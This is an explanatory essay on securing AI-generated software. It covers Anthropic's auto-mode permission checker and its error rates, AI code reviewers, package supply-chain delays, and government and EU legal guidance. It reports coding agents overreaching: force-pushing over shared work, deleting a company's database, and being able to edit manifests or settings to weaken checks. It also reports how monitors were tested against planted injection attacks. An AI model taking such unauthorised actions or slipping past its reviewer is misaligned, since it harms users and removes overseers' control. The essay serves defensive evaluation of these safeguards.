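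In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) compares the hidden scenarios to hiring an outside testing team, which is expensive but effective. He visited the team in October 2025 and was impressed, though he called security software "the last thing you would expect" anyone to build from unreviewed AI code. He also doubted the economics, since McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, or about $20,000 a month. Mechanical Orchard's *The Software Dark Factory* also defends replacing old systems without a human writing or reviewing the new code, provided that a company knows what it wants and how it will prove that the new system delivers it.

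This is hard to prove, because somebody has to think of the right scenarios. A scenario in which a member logs in and downloads her invoice would pass on the club's insecure website. Only a scenario in which she tries to open somebody else's invoice would fail. More than half the flaws that Deng and colleagues found in published apps broke rules that the user had never stated, so people who don't know the rules would probably leave them out of their scenarios too. McCarthy gives no figures for how often StrongDM's software fails, so his account is evidence that a skilled team can work this way, but not of how safe the result is.

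### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's auto mode is the best-documented example of machine review, but it doesn't check everything an agent does. The table, based on Anthropic's current documentation, shows what normally happens to several kinds of action.

| Action | What happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching the project's files | Runs without a check |
| Editing files in the project | Runs without a check, except for some protected files |
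| A command covered by a narrow rule, such as "npm test" | Runs without a check |
| A command covered by a broad rule, such as any Python command | Goes to the reviewing model, because auto mode suspends the rule |
| Installing a package listed in the manifest | The reviewing model normally allows it |
| Deploying to real users, or deleting cloud storage in bulk | The reviewing model blocks it unless the user has clearly approved it |

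Suspending the broad rules closes a large gap, since almost half of Claude Code's users had written rules that let nearly any command through. The exception for packages listed in the manifest suits a project whose developers chose those packages, but an agent can usually edit the manifest without a check, so the exception could also cover a package the agent has just added.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the actions the agent has taken or proposes, except for simple lookups. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations to keep a persuasive argument from swaying the decision. For example, an agent might write that a deletion is safe because the user "implicitly approved it earlier". The model also doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker could have planted instructions there. A separate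 program scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

Withholding information from the reviewing model makes some actions harder to judge. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results of its actions, but the reviewer became worse at catching actions that went too far. When it saw only the actions, it missed the fewest of these, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

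AI review can do more than the short prompt a person used to see. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewing model assesses what the script would do. It cannot assess a downloaded package this way, because the package's code appears in neither the user's messages nor the agent's commands.

The model reviews each action in up to two stages. In the first, it quickly allows or blocks the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage blocks an action, the model considers the same information again and reasons through it before deciding.

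When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user can review a list of blocked actions and approve one for a retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. If no user is available to approve the action, it doesn't run.

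This arrangement suits a developer who knows the project. In late October 2026, however, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps, and many people who use those apps can't program. The club's treasurer would be prompted only after the system had repeatedly refused to continue, so the few decisions left to him would be among the hardest.

### False alarms and misses

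In March 2026, Anthropic measured how often the check blocked harmless actions (false positives) on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. It measured how often the check allowed harmful actions (false negatives) on 52 real cases of overreach, in which an agent did something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
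| Overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them overreach. The first stage alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss, on average, fewer than one of the ten. Both stages together would block about 40 harmless actions and miss one or two. Adding the second stage spares the user roughly 800 needless interruptions but lets through about one more overreaching action. Even so, about five out of six blocks would be false alarms, because harmless actions are so much more common. That is tolerable when a false alarm only makes the agent try again, but it would be much worse if every block stopped the work.

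The 17% is only nine misses in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only overreach that an employee refused or somebody noticed later, so it may leave out the subtlest cases. Anthropic says auto mode is a large improvement for people who had turned all checks off, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully examined every action.

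### Danger and consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR", and the agent overwrites the project's shared history with a force-push. Her request doesn't imply that she accepted the loss of other people's work. A model can learn from many examples that force-pushing is dangerous, but to judge whether this user agreed to it, the model has to infer what she meant from what may be a very short request.

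Auto mode now requires specific consent. Telling the agent "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block unless the user also names the branch. Users can also forbid actions, for instance by writing "don't push". However, the reviewing model finds that instruction by rereading the conversation, so the instruction can be lost when the software shortens a long session. A rule in the settings is safer.

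Independent evidence supports Anthropic's diagnosis. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automated checks in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on tasks such as deleting old files and restarting services. The requests deliberately left out some limits. For example, one asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying to delete only the user's own. The researchers then added the missing limits and resubmitted the same actions.

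| Product | Forbidden actions approved: limits unstated | Limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: limits unstated | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures in the columns for unstated limits are a poor guide to everyday error rates, because most of the rules could not be inferred from the information the checks had. A human stranger would have failed too, but the user would have known whose files she meant, which is her one advantage over any machine. Using larger models didn't solve the problem. Stating the limits also improved the agents' own behaviour, and none of them proposed a forbidden action in 384 repeated tasks.

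Stating the limits wasn't always enough, though. In one run, Codex's check rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and it approved 16 of them anyway, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. Yang, Zhou and colleagues also took the limits from the answer key, so the list was complete, whereas real users will forget some. It still makes sense for a person to say what the agent may touch before it starts, because one sentence can settle dozens of later decisions.

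### Harm in real sessions

In August 2026, Anthropic published several results in favour of making auto mode the default, including the experiment in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. Another result came from real work sessions in May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged whether the user had explicitly asked for it. A score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting records from a live database.

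Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of the manually approved ones. The auto-mode rate was lower at every level of severity Anthropic tested. The harm was real, and manual approval often failed to prevent it.

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions doesn't show how common harm is across all sessions, or that auto mode caused the difference. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and Anthropic's systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode ones. Under the published percentages, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions would be harmful. Auto mode would then have a lower rate of harm among flagged sessions but a slightly higher rate overall. This could happen if a blocked attempt were enough to get a session flagged. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by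 hand may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the number of sessions behind each percentage.

Apollo Research, an outside AI safety organisation, tested the check by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check in response, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That total includes attacks Anthropic had seen while making its changes, but the check also improved on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. Among those, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of the attacks the old one had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the check, so 7% isn't an estimate of how much it misses in normal use.

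A third test provides little evidence of how much auto mode helps, because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without its checks. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of its 720 attempts against recent Claude models in auto mode succeeded, but with the checks turned off, only 0.09% of attempts against recent Claude models did.

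### A safe action can produce unsafe code

Auto mode checks whether an action is dangerous and whether it is authorised. Writing a members' page that lets strangers read the invoices is not destructive, and it falls within the treasurer's request. Edits to the project's files also skip the check. Auto mode would stop the agent from deploying the page without clear permission, but the treasurer would give it, because they want the page online.

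Anthropic doesn't present auto mode as code review. It has auto mode skip these edits because people can examine them later in the project's history. By default, auto mode also blocks an agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved. Both arrangements depend on somebody looking at the code afterwards. If nobody does, a separate check has to replace that review.

### AI review before merging

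An AI code reviewer comments on a pull request or decides whether it can be merged. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested how well such reviewers find known bugs, using 1,000 past changes to open-source projects. In half of the changes, a human reviewer had caught a bug before the merge. In the other half, people had found the bug only after the merge. The AI reviewer succeeded if it described the bug in its first five comments.

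The best AI reviewer, using Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for a model released five months earlier. It found 64.2% of the bugs that the original reviewers had missed. Adding those to the ones people had caught brings the total to 82.1%, assuming people would be just as careful when an AI also reviews the code. Each review cost about $3, compared with $50 for half an hour of a programmer's time at the rate used earlier. The AI did worse on large changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the diff. On a large company's private code, detection fell by as much as 25.5%. AI reviewers were better than people at finding severe bugs, while people more often noticed code that would be hard to maintain.

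*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. The best systems it tested found about a third of known defects, so it recommends using them to assist reviewers and not to decide what gets merged. Two of its three systems couldn't run code or use other tools, which probably explains part of the difference. The paper also shows how helpful comments can mislead a team. Of the comments made by Google's Gemini Code Assist, 78% were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects, so a developer who saw only the comments would greatly overestimate it.

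Finding a bug among five comments is also easier than deciding whether a change is correct. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes to Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong. The best reviewer still accepted 45% of the wrong ones at its most diligent setting and 67% at its quickest. Across all models and settings, the reviewers erred mainly by accepting wrong changes, and they rejected correct ones in fewer than one review in eleven.

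These were hard cases, since the ordinary tests had already removed the obvious failures. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked for. A lenient reviewer is still worth having at about nine cents a review. Shen and colleagues estimate that 17 of every 100 Django changes that pass their tests are wrong. At that rate, the best reviewer would stop about nine of the 17 and let eight through. But a team that treated the reviewer's approval as proof that a change was correct would merge those eight without looking again.

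### Mistakes that build on each other

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) is a fairly direct test of McCarthy's claim that agents now compound correctness. It gave ten agents sequences of 20 requests, each building on the agent's earlier work. The agents completed 95% of requests given on their own but only 51% of the full sequences. That drop alone is weak evidence that mistakes compound, because 20 independent requests, each with a 95% chance of success, would all succeed only 36% of the time. The better evidence is that a request failed about twice as often when it built on an undetected mistake. When the earlier code was correct, the agents built on their own code nearly as successfully as on code written by people.

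Correctness can compound, but only if something catches the errors. The agents couldn't do this themselves. They stopped when their own tests passed, and when asked to judge finished code, they were right 53% of the time, little better than guessing. Telling the agents that a request had failed and giving them one chance to repair it raised the share of completed sequences from 51% to 59%.

This supports StrongDM's decision to keep its scenarios away from the agents that write the code. It also suggests that the scenarios matter more than having a second agent read the code, and that the people who write the scenarios do much of the work reviewers used to do.

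### What practitioners report

AI reviewers are spreading, but from a low base. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests written by agents between 2024 and April 2026. An AI had reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. In most of these, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. A person may also have reviewed it, since the researchers counted only AI reviews.

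Programmers disagree about the results of AI review. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used AI to sort 3,100 articles and online discussions, then worked out the competing explanations by hand. Some writers said that automated review caught real defects, especially those that span several files. Others complained that it found trivial faults and missed serious ones, or confidently reported security holes in safe code. Many thought polished AI code made human reviewers less careful. These opinions often come from early adopters and companies with something to sell, so they are more useful for finding possible explanations than for deciding which side is right.

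Agarwal and colleagues also found that human review of agents' pull requests became more common in the GitHub projects they followed, contrary to the fear that it is disappearing. More than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for pull requests written by people. However, 40.1% of the agents' pull requests had been examined only by the developer who had asked for them, compared with 21.5% for human work. The conclusion therefore depends on whether that counts as independent review.

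AI-written reviews can distract human reviewers from serious problems. Yang, He and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received such reviews found more of the minor problems. They didn't find more of the serious ones or finish sooner, because the AI's comments had drawn their attention elsewhere. A reviewer may do better by examining the risky parts of a change herself before reading the AI's comments.

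### Do similar models miss the same things?

One objection to AI review is that the reviewer may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises this objection to StrongDM's approach, in which AI both writes the code and judges whether it satisfies the user. A human tester is useful partly because she makes different mistakes from the programmer.

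The usual reply is to have a different company's model review the code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested this on 116 programming problems. The reviewer couldn't run the program but could rewrite it. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Who wrote the program | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | Codex with GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
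| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

The reviewer's ability on these problems mattered more than whether it was a different model from the one that wrote the code. Codex improved its own programs considerably but made Claude's worse. Claude fixed three of its own programs and broke three others. Shared blind spots alone can't explain these results, because they would make self-review useless and a different reviewer always helpful.

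Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found some benefit from using different models as reviewers. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of planted errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so that model may just be a better reviewer. The best choice is to combine a capable reviewer from another company with tests that neither model can see. This combination would still miss a requirement that nobody had mentioned to either model.

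### Losing the ability to check

Critics also worry that people who stop reading code will lose the skill to do it. The practitioners in Agarwal's study describe a loop in which heavy workloads lead to shallow reviews, which teach reviewers less and make later reviews worse. Junior programmers lose the most, because they learn partly from experienced colleagues' comments. Stanford Law School fears that when unread software eventually fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it.

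StrongDM would reply that its engineers have moved to a different skill, describing what software must do and testing whether it does. That does take skill, and an agent can help find the cause of a failure. But a person who can't read code has to accept the agent's explanation, and the agents in Cuadron and Gupta's study were poor judges of finished code. How fast people lose the ability to read code is unknown, and the survey by Fawzy and colleagues couldn't show whether programming by hand preserves it.

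A team's programmers could stay practiced at reviewing code without reading every change. If the team merges 200 changes a month, reading 20 chosen at random would take about ten hours, at half an hour each. The team would also learn roughly how often its AI reviewer approves bad code. The treasurer can't review code himself, so for him even a lenient AI reviewer is better than none.

### Nobody to answer for the decision

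When a human reviewer approves a faulty change, her colleagues can ask her why. Stanford Law School argues that StrongDM's method makes it difficult to trace a failure this way, since no human wrote or read the code. A customer who asked how the software was made could get an honest answer about scenarios and satisfaction scores and still not know whether to accept it, because no industry standard sets a passing score.

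Defenders can reply that a name in an approval log was often a poor guide to responsibility too. Somebody at StrongDM still chooses the scenarios, sets the passing score and decides to release the product. A company could record those decisions under a person's name and let customers inspect them. The named person would then be answerable for the system of checks, which describes their role more accurately than a signature on code they never opened. This only works if they can stop a release and have enough time to examine the evidence. Whether they or their employer would be legally responsible is a separate question.

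## Limiting the damage and deciding who answers for it

Every reviewer, human or AI, lets some bad code through. Two other safeguards don't depend on anyone recognising that the code is bad. Containment limits what a harmful program can reach. Legal and professional responsibility gives somebody a reason to prevent harm, because they will have to explain it or pay for it. For coding agents, containment is less developed than responsibility. Jha and colleagues surveyed 142 studies and found that most proposed defences rely on a model's judgement. They call for limits on agents' authority that software can enforce.

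### Limiting what an agent can reach

A sandbox protects the treasurer's computer while the agent works. If the agent installs a package that searches for saved passwords, the package finds only the club's project, and without network access it can't send the project anywhere. The sandbox doesn't protect the members from the finished website, which has to run outside it, connect to the internet and read their invoices. Cutting off network access also stops the agent from downloading packages it needs, so somebody has to list the addresses it may contact, and malware can use any of those addresses to send data out.

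Narrow credentials limit the damage in other systems. A credential is a password, key or token that gives access to something, and a narrow one works for a single task and soon expires. Lawfare mentions an AI coding assistant that deleted a company's database. If its credentials had worked only on a test copy, it could have deleted only the copy. But the club's website needs a key that can read invoices, so if the page never checks who is making a request, a stranger can still read them. Narrow credentials also take effort to create and renew, and work stops when one expires. OWASP recommends both measures for coding agents, but the treasurer will probably have them only if his app builder sets them up.

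### Controlling which packages get in

Pinning a package means specifying its exact version instead of accepting the newest. According to Xie, AI tools often choose loose versions, such as "latest", and may not create a lockfile. A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, including dependencies of dependencies.

Unless a package is pinned to a specific version, it can change after somebody has checked it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company SafeDep demonstrated this in January 2026 with a script that names a package without giving a version. A reviewer would find nothing wrong, because the malicious version doesn't exist yet. Once the attacker publishes it, the unchanged script downloads it on the next run. Pinning would prevent this and takes the script's author almost no effort. However, a pinned package receives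 no security fixes until somebody updates it, and pinning gives no protection if the chosen version was malicious from the start.

Blocking install scripts stops malicious code from running during installation, but not when the finished program loads the package. Some legitimate packages also stop working until somebody approves their scripts. Before npm 12, according to GitHub, a package fetched from a Git repository could replace the Git program on the developer's computer and run code even with scripts turned off. npm now blocks packages from Git repositories unless the developer allows them.

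OpenSourceMalware expects developers with deadlines to approve the scripts anyway. It points out that North Korean attackers kept using automatic tasks, a similar feature of the VS Code editor, after Microsoft turned them off by default in January 2026. This doesn't show that the attacks succeeded as often as before, but the prediction fits what happened with permission prompts. The block will probably work best where developers leave the scripts unapproved.

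The remaining measure is to refuse to install any version published in the last day or so. pnpm, an alternative to the npm package manager, made a one-day delay the default in version 11. npm has had the option since February 2026, but it is off by default, according to Stephane Robert's blog.

### A malicious release that lasts three hours

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 cases from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. The most recent attack, on 31 March 2026, compromised axios, a widely used package for sending web requests.

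Suppose the club's PDF package has been at version 4.2.0 for two months. At 9:00 on Monday an attacker publishes a malicious version 4.2.1, and the registry removes it at 12:06. The table shows which version an agent would install.

| Time of installation | Agent takes the newest version | Agent has a one-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 8:00 | 4.2.0 | 4.2.0 |
| Monday 10:00 | **4.2.1 (malicious)** | 4.2.0 |
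| Monday 13:00 | 4.2.0 | 4.2.0 |
| Tuesday 10:00 | 4.2.0 | 4.2.0 |

An agent that installs the newest version of the package at a random moment on Monday has about a 13% chance of getting the malware, but the delay reduces that chance to zero. This protection doesn't require anyone to examine the package for the club, and the treasurer doesn't need to know about the malware.

The delay helps less when removal is slow. The longest known removal time in the study was two and a half days. In the example, that would keep the malicious version online until 21:00 on Wednesday, and an agent with a one-day delay could install it during the last 36 hours. A strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases. A seven-day delay would have kept out 40, and the removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

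pnpm has another optional rule that would have caught the five releases that a one-day delay let through. It refuses a version that carries weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier version of the same package did. Together, the two rules would have stopped all 41. But Santos-Grueiro found that attackers could have passed the origin rule in 15 of the 17 cases where it raised an alarm, simply by adding evidence. The rule also blocked the latest version of 7.6% of recently updated packages. Among popular packages, a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand caused 14 of the 16 failures. The delay is therefore a better default.

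By default, pnpm holds back versions less than 24 hours old, but it installs one anyway if no older version meets the project's requirements. If the agent asks for "4.2.1 or later", it gets the malware. Stephane Robert's blog is therefore not quite right to say that the delay keeps out every version that new without any configuration. In recent releases, a developer can remove this exception by writing the same one-day figure into the settings herself. Kochan explains in *pnpm 11.0* that changing the figure to zero turns the delay off. An agent that can edit the settings file could do that too, so it shouldn't be able to edit the file.

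Delaying new releases by a day also delays urgent security fixes by a day, so npm warns when the delay is holding back a fix and lets developers exempt particular packages, and pnpm's repair command exempts fixed versions automatically. The delay can also make builds fail. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes how Dependabot can propose a routine update that brings in a dependency only a few hours old, which pnpm then rejects.

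These attacks all involved existing packages, many of them popular enough for a malicious version to attract attention quickly. A delay protects much less against slopsquatting, because an attacker may have registered the invented name months before a model recommends it.

### Does somebody else have to look first?

Delaying installation protects people only if somebody discovers the malware while they wait. If everyone waited a day and only people who had installed the package could discover the malware, the delay would just postpone the harm by a day.

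Discoveries don't have to come from users, though. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) say the delay gives detection tools time to work and the community time to report problems. A security company can scan a new release within minutes without using it in a product. The objection is stronger for malware that scanners don't recognise, such as the xz backdoor, which Freund found only because it was already running on his machine.

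The 3.1-hour median also comes from a period when few people waited before installing new releases. Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that 135 had adopted its delay by the end of April 2026. If most projects adopted a delay, attackers could write malware that does nothing for its first week. Malware might also stay online longer before anybody noticed it. How much longer depends on what share of early discoveries come from users rather than scanners. Registries could reduce the problem by scanning each release before making it available to everyone.

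Few developers will think of adding a delay themselves. Among the 75 adoptions for which security was the only known reason, 43 followed a warning from an automated checking tool. A company that makes an app builder can do more by turning the delay on for its customers. *Everyone Says Vibe Coding Is Insecure. They're Missing Half the Story* says Dyad's builder uses pnpm 11 by default, so users who have never heard of a release delay get at least the loose version of one.

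### What governments advise

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the country's national cybersecurity agency, published *Managing security risks in vibe coding* for organisations on 26 October 2026. The guidance makes users responsible for steering the AI tool and checking the code it produces. It recommends more review, testing and approval as the risk rises, so a prototype without sensitive data needs less than a login system or anything that handles personal information.

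The guidance also warns about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users. A developer who asks "This is secure, isn't it?" may get a yes because she seems to want one. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises asking neutral questions and not treating the model's agreement as proof that code is correct or secure. The developer could instead ask which visitors can open an invoice and what stops the others. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents are poor at judging finished code, so a neutral question removes only one source of error.

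The Canadian guidance suits an organisation with programmers better than it suits the treasurer, and it states that secure, production-ready software still requires technical expertise.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts more of the burden on companies that make AI tools and host software. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, published a list of proposed safeguards on 24 March 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*, he considers the present risks of AI-generated code intolerable for many organisations, but thinks such code could eventually be more tightly restricted than the best existing products. He wants models that write secure code by default, evidence that nobody has planted a backdoor in the model, and AI review of all code, including human-written code. He also wants fixed rules that limit what a program can do even after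 an attacker has compromised it, and hosting platforms that protect against bad code whoever wrote it.

These safeguards would help the treasurer more than the Canadian advice would, because he wouldn't have to do anything. But most of them are still proposals. The NCSC admitted that "no one yet knows exactly what we need to introduce", according to The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks*.

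Defra, the British government's environment department, has stricter rules. It requires human approval before AI output can run a command, write to a database or lead to a merge, and a second reviewer for security-critical code. Applying the first rule to every command would produce the kind of prompts that people approve without reading. The second rule is more practical because it reserves people's attention for the code where mistakes matter most. Defra also repeats the NCSC's view that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI reads, so organisations should reduce the damage such attacks can do.

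### What the law asks

Lawfare expects vibe-coded software to end up in widely distributed applications, where poor quality control could have legal consequences. The most relevant laws are two that the EU adopted in 2024.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices on the EU market. Under the text adopted in 2024, manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting from 11 September 2026, and most of the other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. From that later date, manufacturers must supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. They must also take care that third-party components, such as packages, don't make the product insecure. The act makes no exception for code that a model wrote.

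Under the act, a manufacturer is anyone who develops software, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. These duties don't apply to someone who generates an app only for herself, because she isn't supplying it to anyone. If she sells the app in a store, she becomes its manufacturer even if she can't read its code. The club's website probably falls outside the act, which covers online services mainly when a product needs them to work. A coding agent that people download is a product, so the company that sells it must keep it secure. It is less clear that the company breaks the rules if a secure agent writes insecure code.

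The new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for damage caused by defective products, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume part of it. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work.

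A leak of members' addresses destroys nothing, so the directive would rarely help the members. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is more useful to them because it makes an organisation responsible for the security of the personal data it decides to collect. A club in the EU can owe its members compensation for a leak whether a volunteer, a contractor or a model wrote the website.

The directive's effect is hardest to predict when an app harms the person who generated it. Suppose a woman asks an agent for a program to sort her family photos, and the program deletes them. To get compensation, she would have to argue that the agent was defective. The directive helps her by treating companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. However, its preamble excludes "mere source code" from the definition of a product, so the company might argue that it supplied only code. It could also try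 to reduce her compensation by arguing that she was partly to blame for running a program she hadn't checked. No court has ruled on this under the new directive.

Providers' contracts put much of the risk on the user. OpenAI's general terms of December 2024 for users outside Europe required them to check that output was accurate and suitable, with human review where appropriate. They limited OpenAI's liability to $100 or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever was greater. Lovable also says its customers are responsible for protecting the data in their apps. Such terms can't remove an injured person's rights under the EU directive. The terms matter more when the club has compensated its members and wants to recover the money from the company that made the app builder.

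### Can a person answer for code they cannot read?

Xie thinks that security rules that depend on human review are "not enforcement at all" in vibe coding, and asks who is responsible for a configuration file that nobody considered. TechTarget's *Vibe coding security risks and how to mitigate them* warns that it may become unclear who is responsible when many developers vibe code in the same project, and that there may be nobody who knows how to repair the code when it breaks.

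People are already held responsible for things they can't inspect themselves. A landlord who knows nothing about boilers can be liable if one poisons a tenant. This is fair because she can hire a qualified engineer, and a certificate shows that she did. The treasurer can also fairly be held responsible for choices that don't require reading code, such as whether to leave payments out of the website, use a membership service that professionals maintain, pay a programmer to test the members' area, or take it offline.

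It makes less sense to blame the treasurer for a missing database rule he has never heard of. Blaming him wouldn't prevent the next leak, because the next club's treasurer won't have heard of the rule either. The company that makes the app builder could prevent both leaks by keeping every new table private until the customer chooses to open it. A professional developer is in a different position, because she could have read the code but chose not to.

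App builders can reply that they don't know what each customer's data means. A club's table of names might be a confidential membership list or a public league table, and only the club knows which. That is a good reason to let the club decide who may see the table, but not to make it public by default. These companies would also have to raise prices or remove features if they were liable for every mistake in every app. Limiting their liability to the defaults and packages that they or their agents choose would avoid most of that problem.

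The landlord can look up a qualified engineer, who follows a standard inspection. The treasurer has no equivalent certificate to ask for, and a programmer he hires for two hours has to decide what to test. If the club leaks its members' addresses, it may not have the money to compensate them, and payment would not make the addresses private again, so the safest first version of the members' area would not store addresses.
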